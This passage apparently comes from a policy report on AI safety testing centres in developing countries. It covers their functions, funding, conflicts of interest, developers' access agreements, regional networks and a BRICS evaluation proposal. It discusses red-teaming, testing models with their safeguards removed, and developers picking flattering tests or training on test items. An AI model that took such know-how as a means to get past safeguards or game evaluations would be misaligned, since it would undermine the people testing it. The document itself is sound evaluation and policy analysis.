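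| Eswatini: AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence | Part of the state standards authority | Not public | Announced | AICE Africa | Applied AI delivery | Evaluation, training for regulators, help with adoption |

Governance advice appears in most rows of the table, but only India is preparing its own benchmark. Two people who know the law can advise a minister within weeks, whereas a benchmark needs question writers, translators, reviewers and a scoring rule. Once the team publishes the benchmark, outsiders can also check it for mistakes.

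Applied AI delivery is more common than the table shows, because the parent body often does it. AI Malaysia promotes adoption, India's mission supports companies that build models, and the UAE's Cyber Security Council helped to develop a cybersecurity model. If the parent bodies' work is included, India and the UAE come closest to the full set of functions. The UAE lacks only benchmarking, and India lacks only governance advice, which its institute is supposed to provide. However, separate teams hold India's grants, and nobody yet combines their work.

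A centre with all five functions could use each to improve the others. Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot for crop insurance. Red-teamers find that it invents deadlines when farmers write in dialect. Benchmark writers prepare 200 fixed questions to test for that fault, and evaluators run them after every update. Advisers write a pass mark into the ministry's purchasing rules, and the delivery team repairs the chatbot. This arrangement is weak because the delivery team and the evaluators have the same director, who may have promised the minister a launch date.

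Funding also differs, though seven cases are too few to prove much. The Cape Town hub, the only centre that counts as staffed and funded, depends on foreign aid. The UAE's laboratory, which seems to do the most testing, relies on software from two firms. The Indian and Malaysian institutes have moved more slowly, perhaps because a new public body has to wait for a legal form, a budget line and permission to hire.

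### Eswatini and the near-centres

Eswatini's centre has an unusually clear division of labour. According to allAfrica, the standards authority provides leadership, knowledge of standards and national coordination, while AICE Africa provides technical work, expertise in AI governance, programme development and training. AICE Africa therefore has most of the technical knowledge. If it left before training the authority's staff, Eswatini would have plans for a laboratory but nobody able to run it. The partners intend to hold a regional summit in Mbabane in July 2027, which would be a good time to show a first test.

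Several other countries have some parts of a centre. Vietnam began with a law, which took effect on 1 March 2026 and includes a testing framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including testing requirements for AI systems*. A more explicit earlier draft would have required some high-risk systems to be tested in a controlled environment before sale, and the results could have supported certification, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology opened consultation on Draft Law*.

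If the detailed rules follow the draft, Vietnam will need people to run those tests or check them. *Viet Nam to establish national AI development fund for 2026-2027 period* (Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2026) describes a fund that could pay for this work, although the fund's name suggests that it will put developers ahead of testers. Malaysia's institute, by contrast, will probably start work before the country's law exists.

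In Pakistan, different organisations hold these roles. The Pakistan Digital Authority, a statutory body, has oversight and standards duties for AI, according to the OECD. The National AI Hub, established by the university LUMS, has an agreement with the health ministry to support the development and evaluation of AI for health care, especially for mothers and newborns. The authority could ask the hub to test products, but another organisation would have to test any that the hub had helped to develop. SDPI's *Pakistan’s AI Ambitions* criticises the Islamabad AI Declaration for mentioning audits and assurance without outlining national testing laboratories, benchmarking centres or money for independent safety research.

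In its 2025 strategy, Sri Lanka promised a National Centre for AI to carry out the plan and coordinate government, business, universities and civil society, according to *NCAI drives national AI strategy* in the country's Sunday Times. The strategy includes a monitoring framework, but it is for tracking the strategy's progress, not for testing AI systems. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Digital Economy has separately proposed that countries in the region share evaluation frameworks and security tools. Sharing them may be the more realistic way for a small country to test AI systems.

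Elsewhere in Southeast Asia, governments have given more attention to rules and adoption. In Indonesia, The Jakarta Post's *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued that executive orders and administrative decrees alone were not enough for such a consequential technology. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, Google Cloud ink pact for AI, cybersecurity for gov’t services* (2026) reported that the Philippine technology department had chosen Google Cloud for a multi-year programme to expand AI and strengthen cybersecurity across government. Such a programme needs testing, which the supplier should not do alone.

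China, a middle-income country, differs from all of these because its own companies build some of the world's leading open-weight models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities have started to build a safety benchmark that addresses problems such as data leaks and false answers. A Chinese regulator can call in the developer of a model that does badly, while officials in Nairobi or Colombo usually have to write to a company abroad.

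### Why testing comes last

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) gives one explanation for the lack of testing. Dias wrote the report for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, and drew on interviews with 20 people who work on AI assurance in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. The interviewees would benefit from more spending on their field, but most of the obstacles they describe are specific enough to check.

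Adapting foreign tests takes a long time. BBQ, a well-known benchmark for social bias, covers race, religion, gender and several other categories, but not caste. To make an Indian version, researchers reviewed the question templates by hand, dropping some and adding others, and annotators checked that the results made sense in India. Before testing a model, the researchers also machine-translated the questions into seven languages, had people correct the translations, and designed new measures of bias. For another project, the Indian civil society group Tattle brought together social workers, journalists and people affected by abuse, who wrote or adapted more than 1,000 Hindi prompts about hate speech and sexual crimes.

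Many of Dias's interviewees also named computing power as a major obstacle. The United States has about 75% of the world's GPU clusters, and renting Google Cloud's most powerful GPU option costs about $64,000 a month. Computing power is a serious barrier to testing the largest open-weight models, which may need dozens of advanced GPUs, but a much smaller one to testing everyday products. A hospital's chatbot, for example, usually runs on the supplier's computers. Comparing 30 models on HELM, a large set of benchmarks from Stanford University, took $38,001 in access fees and about 19,500 hours of GPU time. A centre with eight similar GPUs would have to run them continuously for about 100 days to repeat the GPU part, but few centres need to compare 30 models at once.

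The shortage of people is harder to solve. An evaluation may require a programmer, a statistician, a lawyer and someone who knows the clinic or school where the system will operate. Many people with these skills emigrate for better pay. Certification bodies often have too few staff to take on AI, and those staff may not yet understand the new standards. Eswatini's plan to train its standards authority before offering certificates addresses this problem.

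Privacy law can also obstruct testers. To comply with Kenyan law and with other countries' rules on keeping data within their borders, AICE Africa used federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on separate devices, together with blockchain cryptography. Both were costly and difficult. Dias suggests that anonymised data could have given equivalent protection far more cheaply. That may be true of crop records, but a rare disease and a village name can still identify a patient whose name has been deleted.

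American law also stops companies from giving foreign authorities the contents of people's private communications, even in anonymised form, unless their country has a suitable legal agreement with the United States. A Kenyan regulator investigating why an American chatbot had encouraged a teenager to self-harm might therefore be unable to get similar conversations from the company. It would then have to rely on the family's copy of the chat and its own tests.

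Weak demand may be the most stubborn obstacle. Most developing countries have no AI law that requires assurance. One interviewee said that the companies that do it mainly have international clients and are responding to rules such as the EU's AI Act. A new national laboratory could therefore have few customers even if it has good staff.

Governments could create demand for testing as buyers. A health ministry might refuse to pay for any diagnostic tool that has not been tested on local patients, which would give suppliers a reason to commission a test. A purchasing rule might also be safer diplomatically than copying the EU's requirements, because it is harder to present as an attack on foreign companies. Dias warns that a poor country that copied those requirements could face tariff threats, as the EU has, with much less power to resist them. However, a purchasing rule would not cover products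 that people choose for themselves.

Dias recommends that countries begin with a national assessment of AI risks to decide what to test. Where technical tests are too difficult, they could first check organisations' practices and the qualifications of their experts. An inspector could ask whether a hospital records its software's errors, who may switch the software off, and whether anyone checks it after an update. Such an inspection costs little and would expose a hospital that has none of these safeguards, but it should mainly be used to choose which systems need a proper test.

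India has gone further than Brazil towards an institute, although Dias puts initial allocations for trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. Foreign donors may not make up for small budgets, because they often prefer to fund policy work. The Canadian and British bodies that fund the Cape Town hub also support the Asia AI4D Observatory, which began in February 2026. According to LIRNEasia's *AI for development Archives*, it will spend three years producing evidence and building networks for AI policy in South and Southeast Asia. The results may help governments write better rules, but testers will still need separate funding.

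### What firms offer and what they gain

Private firms can supply much of what the centres lack, and each form of help gives both sides a different incentive.

A grant is the simplest form of private contribution. Google invested $1 billion in Africa's digital economy over five years, and some of it went to training and certification, according to Dias. A grant can bring a company goodwill and trained users without the company telling a centre what results to produce. But when the grant is due for renewal, a director who needs next year's payment may put off testing the donor's product. A company that pays for five years in advance therefore has less influence than one that pays the same total in yearly instalments.

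Free computing works like a trial subscription. Six months of the most powerful Google Cloud option would be worth about $384,000, a large gift to a centre with a budget of $2 million. When the credits run out, the centre has to pay, move its work to another supplier or stop. By then, its engineers will have written their tests for one company's systems, which makes moving expensive. They may also have tested that company's models most often because those were the easiest to run.

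Staff are valuable because they know how developers build models and where to look for faults. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, describe ways to attract them, including research sabbaticals from industry, rotating fellowships and joint posts with universities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that even the British institute pays less than the private sector, though it still recruits well. A small centre has less prestige to offer. An engineer on a one-year sabbatical is under some pressure to soften criticism of their company, because the manager they return to may read the report. A university post reduces that pressure, unless the company also funds the university's laboratory.

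A government that relies on a supplier's software may adopt the supplier's idea of what counts as a fault, as could happen in the UAE. Dias lists free alternatives, including Inspect from the British institute, Project Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and Petri from Anthropic. Since Anthropic also sells models, a centre that used Petri to compare Anthropic's models with a rival's should repeat the comparison with another tool. Open code makes such tools easier to trust because anyone can inspect it, but the centre needs someone with the time and skill to do so.

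A contract makes the firm a supplier to the state. AICE Africa is helping to develop EswasaOne, an AI platform for the same standards authority whose staff it will train to assess AI. Both will want the platform to succeed. The arrangement could still be useful, because staff who have struggled with one real system will ask better questions about the next.

With paid testing, the developer pays the tester instead. This could keep a centre running without grants, and it makes companies that profit from AI pay to have it checked. But a tester with a reputation for strictness may lose business. If one laboratory fails 30% of products and another fails 10% for the same fee, a developer with doubts about a product will choose the second. A government could remove that choice by collecting the fees itself and assigning each product to a laboratory.

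Singapore ran a pilot of commercial testing in 2025 that paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 testing firms, across ten industries. In one pair, Asenion, an assurance provider based in Canada and Sweden, and a Taiwanese company whose hiring software has customers in Southeast Asia adapted international testing standards to the region. Dias reports that acceptable error rates differed greatly between clinical tools and customer service chatbots, so a commercial tester should not apply the same pass mark to both.

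Giving testers access to a frontier model costs the developer little, but they can hardly work without it, and the developer can withdraw it. Singapore and Microsoft agreed in June 2026 to test frontier models together and exchange good practice, according to Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. In October, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry that covers skills, responsible adoption and technical exchanges on evaluating Anthropic's models. The company announced the memorandum when it opened its Singapore office, according to Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*.

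The combination gives Singapore technical information and an investor, and gives Anthropic a better relationship with a government that may become a customer. But officials who want the office to grow may find it awkward to publish a bad test result. This pressure would be stronger in a poorer country, where one technology company's investment matters more to the economy. Separate agreements for testing and adoption would help, since a dispute over one would not automatically endanger the other.

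### Keeping the tester independent

A biased tester can mislead people with accurate results. Suppose a centre could run ten equally reasonable tests on a translation model, and the model does badly on three. If the developer's staff help to choose five of the ten, they could leave out those three, and the centre would publish five accurate results that together give a false impression. Kore and Dhawan cite the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which warned that companies can select flattering tests or train a model on the test questions. They also cite whistleblowers who said that AI companies had suppressed safety concerns internally. These claims are a good reason for a centre to repeat a developer's tests instead of accepting the results.

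A ban on private involvement would leave many countries with no testing. Dias argues that private assurance is essential where public agencies lack money and expertise, and that governments should support and oversee outside testers. This is sensible advice, but Dias treats governments as inherently independent. The public bodies behind the Indian, Malaysian and UAE centres also promote or build AI, so the safeguards should apply to ministries as well as firms.

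Publishing methods is the cheapest safeguard. Civil society groups have asked national institutes to make their methods open where possible, according to Kore and Dhawan, while the British institute keeps some details secret so that developers cannot prepare for its tests. A centre can do both by publishing its reasons for choosing a test, the scoring rule, the number of runs and some sample questions, and keeping the remaining questions private until it retires them. If it also announced its choice of tests before seeing any results, it could not quietly drop any that went badly.

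Readers also need to know about the centre's interests. Each test report could list the money, free computing, staff and software that the centre received from the developer and its main competitors over the previous three years. It should also say whether the developer saw a draft and whether it could delay or block publication. The developer can reasonably be allowed to correct factual errors or remove a dangerous detail, but not to veto the findings. Disclosure lets a hospital decide whether to ask for a second test before buying, although it does not remove a conflict of interest.

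Using several suppliers helps only if their tools differ. Suppose 100 agents have a serious flaw and each of two tools misses 10 of them. If the tools' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about one flawed agent. If both tools use the same list of attacks, they may miss the same 10, and the second tool would then add cost without catching anything more. Before buying a second tool, a centre should therefore run both on systems with known faults and compare what they miss.

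Separate budgets protect the centre when its funding is up for renewal. Companies could pay into a common fund whose board decides what to test, so that none of them would be paying for a particular result. Capping each company's contribution at a tenth of the centre's income would allow the centre to lose any one of them and keep most of its staff. The testing team needs its own budget line within government for the same reason.

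Singapore also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation means that an outside body checks whether a tester is competent. Emerging economies could adopt the idea, but Dias warns that very demanding professional standards could drive out of business local testers, who often lack internationally recognised credentials. A country might then depend on a few foreign auditors who know the local languages badly. A practical examination would be fairer. The accrediting body could give every applicant the same chatbot with twenty hidden faults, some of which appear only in a local language, and count how many each applicant finds.

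## How the centres relate to the institutes of wealthy countries

The British and American institutes can often examine a frontier model before its release, but even a competent and independent centre in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur usually has to wait for the public version or use an open-weight model. A bigger budget would not remove this difference, because early access depends on the developers and, increasingly, on the American government.

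### Agreements with developers

In 2023 leading developers, including Anthropic, agreed to give the British government early access to their models for safety tests, according to Kore and Dhawan. No law enforces the agreement, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers cooperate partly because they get free expert testing and can fix faults before customers find them.

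The American centre announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with few or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

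These agreements are voluntary too, but the US government has more influence over American companies than the British government does. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model above a secret threshold before "trusted partners" receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order also has no public criteria for trusted partners, so a foreign centre cannot tell whether it could qualify. In August the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

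Britain's 17-day loss of access in the autumn of 2026 began with a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The administration wanted American systems secured before developers shared new models with partners. Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the company had twice in a month not submitted a model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

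A tester needs the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's government. A new centre in an emerging economy would have less to bargain with than Britain, which is a close American ally and had three years of testing experience to offer.

### What each kind of access can reveal

| Question | Pre-deployment access | Public access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can testing start? | Before release | After release | After release |
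| Can the centre test without safeguards? | Often | Rarely | Yes, if it can remove them |
| Can it repeat the test a year later? | Only if the developer keeps that version available | Only if the developer keeps that version available | Yes |
| Who can stop the test? | The developer or its government | The developer or its government | No outsider, once the centre has a copy |

Testing a model without its safeguards matters because the model may refuse questions it could answer. Suppose a centre asks a public model 200 questions about attacking a power station, and the model refuses 180 and answers 20 correctly. The centre learns that the safeguards usually work, but not what an attacker who got past them would gain. Without safeguards, the model might answer only 30 questions correctly, which would make it not much more dangerous. But if it could answer 170, public safety depends heavily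 on the safeguards, and the government should want to know how easily they fail.

Early access to a model gives its developer time to fix what the testers find. But the developer may change the model again before release, and the test does not cover the finished systems that others build on the model. The results may also be too sensitive to publish.

Public access is better for a ministry deciding what to buy, because the centre tests the product people will use, including its filters. A Kenyan team could put 500 Kiswahili questions to a commercial chatbot without asking anyone in London or Washington. The team should record the date and version, since the developer may update the model between rounds of testing. It may also need the developer's permission to ask dangerous questions, because hundreds of requests for malicious code could get its account suspended.

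Even a released model may be unavailable abroad. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, and Anthropic received approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers. Under such restrictions, a centre in Lagos might be unable to test a model that criminals could steal and use against Nigerian banks.

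Once a centre has downloaded an open-weight model, it can remove the safeguards, study the model's inner workings and test it on confidential records without sending them to a company. Size is the main practical obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Holding it in memory requires thirteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and running it takes more.

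The British institute found that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of what a centre misses by testing only open models. It would learn about a dangerous hacking ability too late to warn of its first appearance, but perhaps soon after criminals could download a model that has it. Tests of open models are a useful guide to the general abilities of closed ones, but a poor guide to their safeguards. If a centre finds that an open model's safeguards fail in Kiswahili, it still knows nothing about the safeguards of the closed model in a bank's app. A team that is bad at removing safeguards or writing prompts may also underestimate what the open model can do.

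### China's own developers

China is a middle-income country, but its regulators have leading AI developers in their own country. The industry ministry is developing a national safety benchmark through a research centre, which has invited companies and experts to help. According to the business information association BIIA, the benchmark will cover 31 risks and assess generative models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a model many unusual inputs to find failures.

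Chinese officials are well placed to ask a developer for an unreleased model, its training records or a meeting with its engineers. The developer has a strong reason to agree because it needs the government's goodwill to do business. Access therefore depends more on where developers are based than on how rich the country is.

The Chinese benchmark may have limited use elsewhere. Companies are helping to design a test that may be used on their own models, a conflict of interest similar to the one in the UAE's laboratory. In China, "content safety" also usually covers political speech that the state forbids, so a democracy could not adopt that part. The tests of robustness and privacy would be easier to reuse. If China published the results for its open-weight models, centres elsewhere could check a sample instead of running all the tests themselves.

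Some other emerging economies have developers too. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) counted the UAE among the countries developing AI close to the frontier. India supports twelve teams building models. In return for subsidised computing, it could require them to submit each model for testing before release. This would give its institute experience of pre-deployment testing without needing any foreign company's consent.

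### The Delhi mapping of eleven institutes

*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, compares the governance, objectives and functions of eleven existing and planned institutes. It covers Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada, India, Brazil, Kenya and China. The researchers wanted to represent each region and include its major jurisdictions, according to *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South*, published by Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, the German foundation that supported the work.

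*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, the earlier IAPS comparison by Araujo, Fort and Guest, also covers the first seven. The Delhi researchers added India, Brazil, Kenya and China. For three of these four, the mapping mostly compares intentions, since India's institute has not yet been formally constituted, Kenya has only an envoy's office and Brazil has only a proposal.

*Operationalising AI Safety* (2025), by the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, warns that the experience of older institutes may not fully transfer to new ones. New institutes may have less money and expertise, and they face local risks such as bias and low digital literacy. The paper also warns that the international shift from safety towards innovation could harm countries where these risks persist. It advises new institutes to involve several groups in their governance, seek better representation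 in international safety work, and allocate their money and technical resources strategically.

The advice is sensible, but each part of it requires time from the same staff. If an institute with ten experts assigns two to international meetings and two to consultations at home, it has six left for testing. An institute with poor access to frontier models should probably have those six test the systems its own ministries are about to buy, because the ministries can demand access as customers.

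### Build an institute, share one or rely on others

A government can build its own institute, share one with its neighbours or rely on results from abroad.

A government has the most control when it builds its own institute. A national institute can test a tax chatbot on real taxpayers' files, which few ministers would send to another country, and can start investigating an accident the day it happens. It can also sign agreements with developers and exchange methods with institutes elsewhere. A government that relied on London for its results would have had to wait out the 17-day interruption with no say in how long it lasted.

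However, a national institute would not have had the missing models either. If fifty countries each hired ten testers, those 500 scarce experts might spend much of their time running the same English tests on the same public models. Adan and colleagues note that it could be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to join the international network. Their objection applies mainly to frontier testing, but no foreign institute is likely to check Kenya's tax chatbot, so even a small country has good reason to keep a few testers of its own.

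Sharing an institute reduces this duplication. Neighbours could pool their testers, as the ASEAN network is meant to do, and a developer could sign one agreement instead of eleven. Regional institutes could also represent many countries in the international network.

A developer might still refuse because sharing a model with more governments raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each of eleven governments receives a copy of an unreleased model and has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. The shared institute could reduce the risk by keeping the model at one secure site and sending members only the findings. Relying on a shared institute would also mean waiting, since the regional bodies planned for Southeast Asia and Africa are not yet operating, and a health ministry may need to choose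 a diagnostic tool this year.

Relying on foreign results costs the least and works best for dangers that vary little between countries. If British testers find that a model can break into a common database program, a bank in Lima that uses the program is also at risk. Peru would gain little by repeating the test, and could instead spend the money on fixing its databases and on testing chatbots in Quechua, which the British institute is unlikely to do.

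But foreign institutes can stop publishing, as the American centre has, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Congress started asking why in August 2026. The centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent head and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings.

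A friendly institute may have reasons to withhold results. Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to submit models if the findings will be shared widely, and that governments may keep results about cyberattacks and other security matters to themselves. A foreign government may therefore be least likely to receive the findings it most needs.

Most governments will need to combine these approaches. A small country could rely on foreign test results for hacking and biological risks, share the cost of designing language tests, and keep a small team at home to test the systems its ministries use. India and Brazil are large enough to justify more testing of their own, particularly if they build models.

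### Tiers in the international network

Members of the international network take part in joint tests and help write its guidance, but membership does not oblige developers to give them models. It was unclear at first how a country could join, and in November 2024 Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions. This informality probably helped Kenya, which had no institute, but it left countries such as India and Brazil without clear requirements to meet.

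Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership.

| Tier | Who would qualify | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or an equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups and use some shared resources, without a vote |
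| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Advise and join particular projects |

Under these rules India and Malaysia would probably qualify as associates and the Cape Town hub as an observer. Kenya joined on the same terms as the other members, but under these rules it might have become an associate with no vote. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist including the Chinese government, so they suggested admitting particular Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations as associates or observers. Companies would be observers at most, to limit their influence.

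Tiered membership would let more countries join the network without giving every new member access to sensitive methods, which matters because some have weak cybersecurity. But the countries with the least access to models would also have the least influence over what the network tests. A government might also announce an institute mainly to qualify for a vote, so the network would need to check whether the institute had any testers.

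The proposed secretariat would have reserved permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, with other core members rotating through one to three more. That plan makes less sense two years later, because the American centre has no permanent head and does not publish its findings. Recent contributions would be a fairer basis for seniority. Kenya's team would then get credit for scoring the Kiswahili answers in the ten-language test, which few other members could have done.

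Two of the other suggestions could help emerging economies sooner than a new title would. A joint fund could pay for members with few resources to take part in working groups. Institutes could also freely share low-risk information, such as how they were organised, which models they test and for what, their testing software and their definitions of an AI incident. They could share nearly all of this with non-members too.

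### The Global South AI Safety Research Network

Organisations in countries without an institute can cooperate through the Global South AI Safety Research Network, which launched in Delhi on 20 February 2026 as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founding partners are Digital Futures Lab, a responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own institutes soon. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the first year:

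- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- guidelines for public purchasing
- better evaluation methods, including for effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI health tools help doctors and other clinicians

None of this work requires early access to a frontier model. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what it could find. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", and a chatbot that takes it literally could miss an emergency. A laboratory in London might never think to test for this, but a midwife and a programmer could do so in an afternoon on a public chatbot.

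The network has no state authority, so it cannot make a hospital or a developer act on its findings. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said that companies currently face "no penalty of not being safe". The purchasing guidelines could help create a penalty if ministries adopted them. The network will also have to manage its relations with companies, since Microsoft offered support at the launch and sells AI to some of the same governments.

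Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, noted that other safety networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. He asked them to coordinate and to concentrate on problems that need cross-border cooperation. Africa, for example, has more than 2,000 languages, and Masakhane's language hub is working on only about 50, according to its director, Chenai Chair. If two networks each wrote a Kiswahili benchmark, they would use native speakers' time that could have gone to a language with no benchmark.

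Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network "timely but also late". He also argued that the privileged "global north" in AI consists of only two countries and a handful of firms. That autumn, even Britain, a rich country with an admired institute, had to wait for the US government, which supports his argument.

### South Africa's proposal to BRICS

At a summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa suggested another route, in which BRICS would set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. BRICS is a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and the UAE. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted to back the mechanism with principles of human control, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that strengthen as models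 become more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. He cited the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies should face outside checks and audits.

The word "mechanism" does not specify what form the body would take. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Ramaphosa warns against 'reckless' AI approach*, describes the mechanism as an independent international panel. A panel could review other people's tests with a few dozen scientists and a small secretariat, while a body that ran its own tests would need engineers, computers and a secure site. The proposal has no public budget, host or timetable for either version.

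The main attraction of BRICS is China's membership. If Beijing agreed, BRICS evaluators might examine leading Chinese models before release, which the Global South network cannot arrange by itself. They would probably still have no access to American models until release. According to *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* (Patel, 2026), Ramaphosa also backed China's own AI plan for BRICS. His support may make Beijing more receptive.

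China's membership would also make it difficult for the body to be independent, because China would be a powerful member while the body judged Chinese companies, and it might try to block an embarrassing report. India would be very reluctant to reveal weaknesses in its government's AI systems to a body that included China, a military rival. The body would need a rule that no member can veto a finding, and it should probably leave government systems to national testers.

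BRICS could try out joint testing on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can test without permission. Teams in São Paulo, Delhi and Cape Town could put the same questions to one model in Portuguese, Hindi and isiZulu, agree on the scoring in advance and publish the results on the same day. If the model did badly and China accepted publication, other members would have some reason to trust a permanent body.
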